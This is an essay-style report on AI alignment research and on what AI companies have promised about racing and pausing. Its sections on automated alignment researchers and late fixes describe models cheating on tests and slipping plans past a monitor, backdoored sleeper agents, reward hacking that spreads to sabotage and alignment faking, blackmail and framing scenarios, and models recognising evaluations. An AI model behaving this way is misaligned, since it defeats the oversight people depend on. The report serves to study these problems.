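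That is impressive for two and a half days, though Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covers only the ten failures. The two models are also very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap might be much larger for a developer trying to align a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through a lot of further reinforcement learning. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, the kind for which somebody already has a test.

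### Who checks the assistant

In this study another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the checking. It read the code for every method before training began, and after each run it searched the automated researchers' reasoning for signs of cheating. It found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most were fairly innocent. In 26, a researcher resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. One researcher called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases a researcher made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating.

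The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor may share the blind spots of the model it was watching. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat, but warns that this might not hold for later models.

Checking is harder when there is no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They worry that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), because the AI assistants could make mistakes that nobody notices.

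Experts can check the answers to some research tasks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Other tasks depend on judgement, and human judgement is unreliable for some of them, such as combining evidence or deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a system that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. It will pass all three less than 1% of the time if the tests are independent, but it could pass all three 20% of the time if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. AI assistants that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions too, so a thousand of their papers may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent papers would.

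People also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think that an AI system's errors will be harder to find, partly because developers train it to produce work that people approve of. This training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may also look strange to a human reviewer, or too natural to question. For example, an assistant might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Many failures are currently easy to catch. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of cases.

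Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues worry that there may be only one chance to get alignment right, because developers might discover a mistake only by releasing a misaligned AI. They see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. Developers could train assistants on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break hard judgements into pieces small enough to check.

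A scheming assistant would be worse, since it could look for the errors that its reviewers miss and make them on purpose. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats this as a separate problem from ordinary failures of evaluation. More hopefully, it suggests that automated researchers could run experiments, where results are easier to check, to test and improve the methods that people use to supervise AI. Starting there seems sensible, but even the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise begins with an assistant that somebody has already confirmed isn't scheming. A developer that wants to leave alignment research to AI therefore has to do some of it beforehand.

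### Removing a bad habit afterwards

The best-known experiment on late fixes is "Sleeper Agents", which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to misbehave. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so that it looked safer than it was. This showed that a late fix can fail, but because the researchers had put the flaw there themselves, it remained unclear whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.

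In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, but they also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had rewarded them for these other behaviours. The most reliable of the remedies the researchers tried was inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it no longer becomes misaligned in other ways. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other respects, and that permission to cheat removes that association.

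In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail. The model could pass only by cheating, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran, and the prompt contained hints about how to do so. Within 24 training steps, it was cheating nearly every time.

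They then gave it opportunities to misbehave that were unrelated to programming. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop this. In another, it works as a trading assistant and would gain influence if a human colleague broke the rules, so it has a reason to frame one. The five models that had learned to cheat without any remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Fixing the tests so that cheating was impossible also worked.

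Jose and Stastny tested whether they could get the same protection earlier. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than with no protection at all. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. So acting during the reinforcement learning helped, but acting earlier did harm.

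Inoculation prompts aren't entirely reliable. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the AI Security Institute, also tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some of the same spread of misalignment, but according to Jose and Stastny, they found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models they tested.

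Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a late fix more directly in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which in earlier experiments had also made models praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard test questions fell almost to zero. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding tasks, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. A model that had never been trained on the insecure code gave no misaligned answers.

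A fix that works more than 99% of the time is probably good enough for a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for a system that takes many consequential actions without supervision. A developer that didn't know about the insecure code would also have had no reason to ask for Python strings. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already seen something similar in their more realistic setting, where a model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

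Mixing good examples in with the bad ones can hide misalignment even better than adding them afterwards. When a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Inoculation prompts can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In a test closer to reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none when the prompt was a harmless one of similar form.

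Late training can also do a lot of good. In an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. Together with Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, these results make it hard to argue that a developer must align a model from the beginning or not at all.

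But "late" in these experiments means after pretraining and before release, when people can still retrain, compare and discard the models. The win-first view would delay alignment work until a system is at least as capable as people, and none of these experiments tests that. They do suggest that a developer in a hurry could train bad habits into its models without noticing, since a race would probably lead to more reinforcement learning on badly checked tasks.

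### Starting before the model is an assistant

If late fixes don't fully remove a problem, starting earlier might help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether training text about AI affects how they behave. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. For two others, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the training text, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

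They then asked each model whether an AI assistant would take the aligned or the misaligned action in thousands of invented scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out the material about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. Stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. On questions from a textbook that had no matching stories, the stories of well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

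All four models then went through the same later training, including safety training. With a prompt that told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, so the benefit of the stories lasted through later training. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training, so the later training had corrected the harm from that text. Adding the good stories only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could wait until then and lose fairly little. Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

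These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, OpenAI tried the stories on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. It added 230,000 of them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Afterwards the model still did slightly better on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. In tests where it carried out tasks with tools as an agent, it did no better than a model trained on stories about bad AI or on no stories at all. On one set of chat questions, stories about bad AI produced better behaviour than stories about good AI. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so the results don't rule out that the two would work well together.

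There is some evidence that earlier training can change what a model learns from later alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a model read documents about the written principles it was supposed to follow before they trained it on examples of good behaviour. This substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents. Two models with identical later training could also end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. The documents seem to influence how a model interprets ambiguous examples.

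*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to choose which ship an invented shipping business should send on a trading run. The model first read documents totaling 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about a charter of fair principles. It then saw 8,192 worked examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't reveal which of the two mattered. When the researchers gave it cases where fairness and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The paper also found that a problem arises when the later examples contradict the documents.

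They repeated the experiment with one change. In 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%), the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. The early training also did rather poorly at filling gaps in the worked examples. When these illustrated five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

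This suggests that a small amount of late training can override a large amount of early training, which would support waiting if the last people to train the model were always trying to align it. In a race, the last stage may well be more reinforcement learning for capability, and a few badly chosen rewards could then undo earlier alignment work without changing how the model talks. Developers therefore can't rely on early or late alignment work alone. The experiments support checking alignment at each stage, which takes time that a racing developer would rather not spend.

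### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on tests, which frontier models can often recognise. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming in AI models, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly at a task, and tested training meant to prevent them. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, rare but serious failures remained, and models often became more aware of being evaluated.

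A fall in bad behaviour could therefore mean that the training had worked or that the model had learned to recognise the test. To tell which, the researchers relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer, where a model may note that a situation looks artificial. They warned that training which made this reasoning less transparent could hide misalignment instead of removing it. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

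The same doubt applies to early alignment training. OpenAI notes that reading about alignment might make models better at spotting tests without making them more aligned. When Sonnet 5 was aligning Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested. OpenAI also builds a test of deception from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, which should be harder to distinguish from normal use. Neither precaution would help much if a model recognised tests without mentioning it.

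This is a serious difficulty for the win-first view, which leaves the most important tests until the end, when the model is likely to be best at recognising them. Results from weaker models would at least give the developer something to compare with. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, its successor in 2% and the next in none. A developer that has watched its models become more aware of tests will trust the zero less than one that starts testing only with the last model.

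### The research programme and the win-first view compared

Alignment research as these experimenters practise it differs from the win-first view in more than its timing.

| | Alignment as a research programme | The win-first view |
|---|---|---|
| When the work starts | During training, on each generation of models | Once the developer has a secure lead |
| What counts as success | A fix that also works on new tests, larger models and after further training | Reaching AGI or ASI first, and aligning it afterwards |
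| Who checks | Colleagues, outside researchers and AI monitors, on models they can compare | The winner, with help from its own AI systems |
| What would hold up a model | Evidence of a serious failure, or too little evidence that it is safe | Before the race is won, very little |

Researchers can discover that they were wrong while the mistake still does little harm. Tice and colleagues reported a promising method in January 2026, and by March OpenAI had found that the benefit mostly disappeared in a more realistic setting. Golechha and colleagues disagreed with Anthropic about inoculation prompts, and Jose and Stastny then built a third version of the experiment. This work took months and several teams with access to suitable models. A company that has just won the race may be the only one with a system worth testing, and it would have good reasons not to share it.

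The research programme has no agreed standard for deciding that a model is safe enough. Bowkis and colleagues want a developer to deploy the next generation only if the combined evidence shows that the risk is low and the estimate is trustworthy, but nobody knows how to make such an estimate for a superintelligence. The Petri score that Chen and colleagues use has no pass mark either. Opus 4.8 scored 72%, and Anthropic released it. That may have been reasonable, because an audit designed to provoke bad behaviour will provoke some. But without an agreed standard, a developer could run all of these experiments, publish them and still release its models on the same dates as before.

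A company can therefore employ excellent alignment researchers and still put winning first. Its experiments would look the same to outsiders as those of a company that put alignment first, until one produced a bad result shortly before a release.

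## What the companies have said and promised about racing and stopping

### OpenAI's founding emails and Charter

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, probably the leading AI laboratory at the time, a year earlier. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and the emails became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

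Altman was stating the first premise of the win-first view, but he didn't suggest that safety could wait. A month later he described the new laboratory's mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He didn't say which he would give up if he couldn't be both first and safe.

OpenAI's founders also believed that whoever came first might gain lasting power. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create "an AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they objected to a company structure that would have let Musk become a dictator. The case for making sure the right people win depends on some agreement about who those people are, and OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on that less than two years after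 starting the company.

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

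The Charter contradicts the win-first view because it commits OpenAI to helping a rival win if that rival is careful enough. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anyone who believes that could conclude that no rival qualifies, however close it is to AGI. The promise is therefore weakest when the whole field is careless, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

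### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it didn't take the downsides of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare. The article also quotes Anthropic, which describes building a technology it considers very dangerous as "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman's reasoning in 2015 was nearly the same, but OpenAI is now one of the companies that a more careful developer is supposed to keep up with.

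This reasoning can make the field less safe when several people follow it. OpenAI began partly as an alternative to Google, Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each founder may have been right that the new company would be more careful. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so a new competitor has to be considerably more careful than the existing ones to make the field as a whole safer.

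Amodei's answer is the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic gets rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei claims that this can make AI less risky than it would be if the company didn't exist, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. But the British government was asking companies for such documents at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

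Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this is too small a benefit to justify speeding up the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can push others to do better from second place or a tie for first. If that's right, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't. This gap is serious because Amodei has promised to stop only if he finds out that it can't.

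### The rules on stopping

Safety frameworks are supposed to make such promises more precise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. This promise always had exceptions, though people often remember it as unconditional. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

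OpenAI put a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

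The argument behind both clauses is stronger for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds fairly little danger. But a second AI system that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk of disaster. Also, if several companies have such a clause, a single reckless developer could give all of them a reason to lower their standards, even if their standards stay above that developer's.

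In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on Risk Reports and on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

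Of all the companies' rules, this one comes closest to the win-first view, because it makes stopping depend on being ahead. It still differs from that view, because Anthropic does alignment work whether or not it has a lead. The condition may rarely apply, since the few months that usually separate the American companies may not count as a significant lead. Anthropic probably did more than its rule required when it delayed its next model for six weeks in November.

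Anthropic's reason for the change is plausible but not obviously right. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, and its rivals slow down a little instead of speeding up. A defender of version 3.0 could reply that the model leaves out the influence a careful company loses by falling behind. They could add that a weaker promise the company would keep is better than a promise to stop alone, which it would probably break under pressure. Both replies are fair, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to continue development.

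### Amodei's turn to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". This is a respectable version of the claim that alignment can come later, applied to an early stage of the race that he now thinks is over.

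Amodei's proposals for regulation became stricter over about a year. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted outside testers to check the most powerful ones for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that failed. He acknowledged that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that the rules would then have to be stricter.

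By September, he wanted companies to slow down the improvement of the models themselves. He gave two reasons, the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors and the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
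- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which slows it only a little. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. If so, their quick agreement isn't surprising, because each could support a common slowdown without having to begin one.

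The government's response was much weaker than what Amodei had asked for. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

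### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In his second pacing essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, a technology newsletter, summarises them:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess a model whenever they started to train it or use it in-house, as well as before its release.
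- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A developer could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

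The rules on training and in-house use are a change from June, when Amodei was mostly concerned with release. They cover systems that no customer sees, which companies are under the least commercial pressure to align.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits because the wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. If each generation of AI takes 90 days to build the next, a 90-day wait doubles the cycle. If AI later becomes good enough to build its successor in 14 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle from 14 days to 104, more than sevenfold. The effect would be smaller in practice, because a developer could keep working on the successor with its older models during the wait.

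Anthropic says that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure.

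For the sake of argument, Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk, but 12 weeks would fall far short. Amodei describes the 14 days as a small first step. A company that waited 90 days alone would give up much more than one that waited along with its rivals. But Amodei also calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end the wait without breaking a promise.

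### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They stayed at the office wondering how to alert people. Curi and colleagues report that when he wrote the essay in September 2026, he considered "racing forward at all costs" absurd. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until there were shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply also called *An Alien Mind*, takes him to mean that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary, but can't solve the problem alone.

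On 22 November, Pachocki suggested how a shared limit might work. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. He would measure the level partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a model at that level typically gives the right next token a probability of about one half.

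Developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100 on a logarithmic scale. If one developer splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their models score 0.80 and about 0.63 per token. Lower scores are better, so only the second model would cross a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this part of the problem.

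Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit but think other ways of pacing would work better. They note that an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit still has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also captures improvements in training methods that get more out of the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, making this point.

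It's also unclear what a developer would have to achieve before it could go past the limit. Pachocki gave the example of a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, two companies could both sign up to the limit and disagree about whether either had kept to it.

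Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and these could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They also want many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Their position directly rejects the win-first view, because if even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might be beyond control, winning the race and then aligning the system would not be enough.

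In a post about the essay, Altman wrote that this wasn't "a natural position" for him to be excited about, since he loves technological acceleration, but that he loves people more. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also quotes him as calling it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Altman and Brockman don't say at what point AI would be too much smarter than people, and they still think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

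### The case against common limits

Scott Bessent objects that the United States can't risk any of this. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said of China in September. Two to four waits of 90 days could indeed use up a lead of 6 to 12 months if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. But they probably would slow somewhat, because they would have fewer American advances to follow. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and on copying models, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Whether those controls would be tight enough is a matter of judgement, and Bessent skips the question by treating any pause as a defeat.

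David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a company worried about the pace of AI can slow down on its own. He is right, and both Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

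This is a useful reply to any executive who says only the law can make his company careful. But when one company slows down, the others needn't, and in Gan's model one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule would. The companies may also not be free to make such a rule themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support, presumably because competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back a product. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI is making important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and Zuckerberg's example doesn't help with that.

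Smaller companies suspect a different motive. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulation suited to developers who can afford large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint and his objection that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it.

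Amodei's rules wouldn't apply to a start-up like Argil unless it got close to the frontier. A capability limit would be an odd way to protect a lead, because it would hold back the leaders first while companies behind them could carry on until they reached it. But audits and embedded evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, and once several companies had stopped at the same limit, the ones that already had customers and data centres would do best. So the charge is stronger against the audits and evaluators than against the capability limit. Even if Le Pogam is right about the motive, a rule that benefits its author can still reduce the danger.

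His point about officials is harder to answer. The five principles would let an agency block any frontier model, but the president wants to win the race. Under pressure from the White House, the agency might approve every model, or block only those from companies the White House dislikes. In June, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would help only if the courts or Congress enforced it.

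### What the words can prove

None of these documents states the whole win-first view. Several state parts of it, and some others merely fit it.

| Document or speaker | Part of the win-first view | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's emails, 2015 | Someone will build AGI anyway, so others should beat Google to it | States this part, but asks for safety at the same time |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | None | Contradicts the view by promising to help a careful rival |
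| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival's carelessness can justify weaker safeguards | Fits the view |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Stopping depends on having a lead | Fits the view |
| Amodei's pacing essays, 2026 | Authoritarian states must not build AI first | States this part, but wants alignment work done now |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | None | Contradicts the view by rejecting a sole winner |
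| Bessent, September 2026 | Nothing else matters if China gets ahead | States this part and doesn't mention alignment |

Altman has also described a much starker version to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. It was one of three proposals that he said the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In it, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. This would solve the win-first view's biggest practical problem, that rivals catch up while the winner works on alignment. But the winner's AI would have to attack data centres around the world on its owner's orders, so it would already need to be quite well aligned. Describing the proposal to employees doesn't mean that Altman endorses it, and his essay with Brockman suggests that he doesn't.

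Private messages are better evidence of what people believed than public essays, so the emails of 2015 and 2017 are worth more than their length suggests. Public statements are most convincing when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its perplexity figures, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, thanked it for doing so to its own real disadvantage. It's harder to say how much companies lose by talking about restraint. Martin expected shares in companies that slowed down to fall, and AI shares did fall in the week after Amodei's September essay. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay and its 14-day wait. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but investors evidently didn't think the company was giving up the race.

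Promises also differ in whether anyone can check them. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems could find out whether the company used a new model for capability research on its tenth day. Nobody could check Anthropic's promise to stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, because that depends on what its leaders believe. Even when a promise can be checked, outsiders need the company to let them see enough to do it. Mowshowitz reports that the embedded evaluators haven't had the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

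## How much staff, computing power and testing time safety receives

AI developers are always short of computing power and experienced researchers, and a rival may release a model while they are still testing theirs. Outsiders can learn something about a company's priorities from how it divides its staff, computing power and time, but nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves or from unhappy former employees.

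### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of resources to alignment in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives as reasons that the company had no way to control such a system and expected its existing methods to fail because they relied on human supervision.

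The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. They needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results. They would then search it automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious patterns in its internals, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks caught the worst cases.

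The OpenAI Superalignment team's plan to hand most of the research to AI partly resembles the win-first view, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, was on the team. But OpenAI planned to start immediately and to align the automated researcher before relying on it.

OpenAI set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this work, to be used over the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one.

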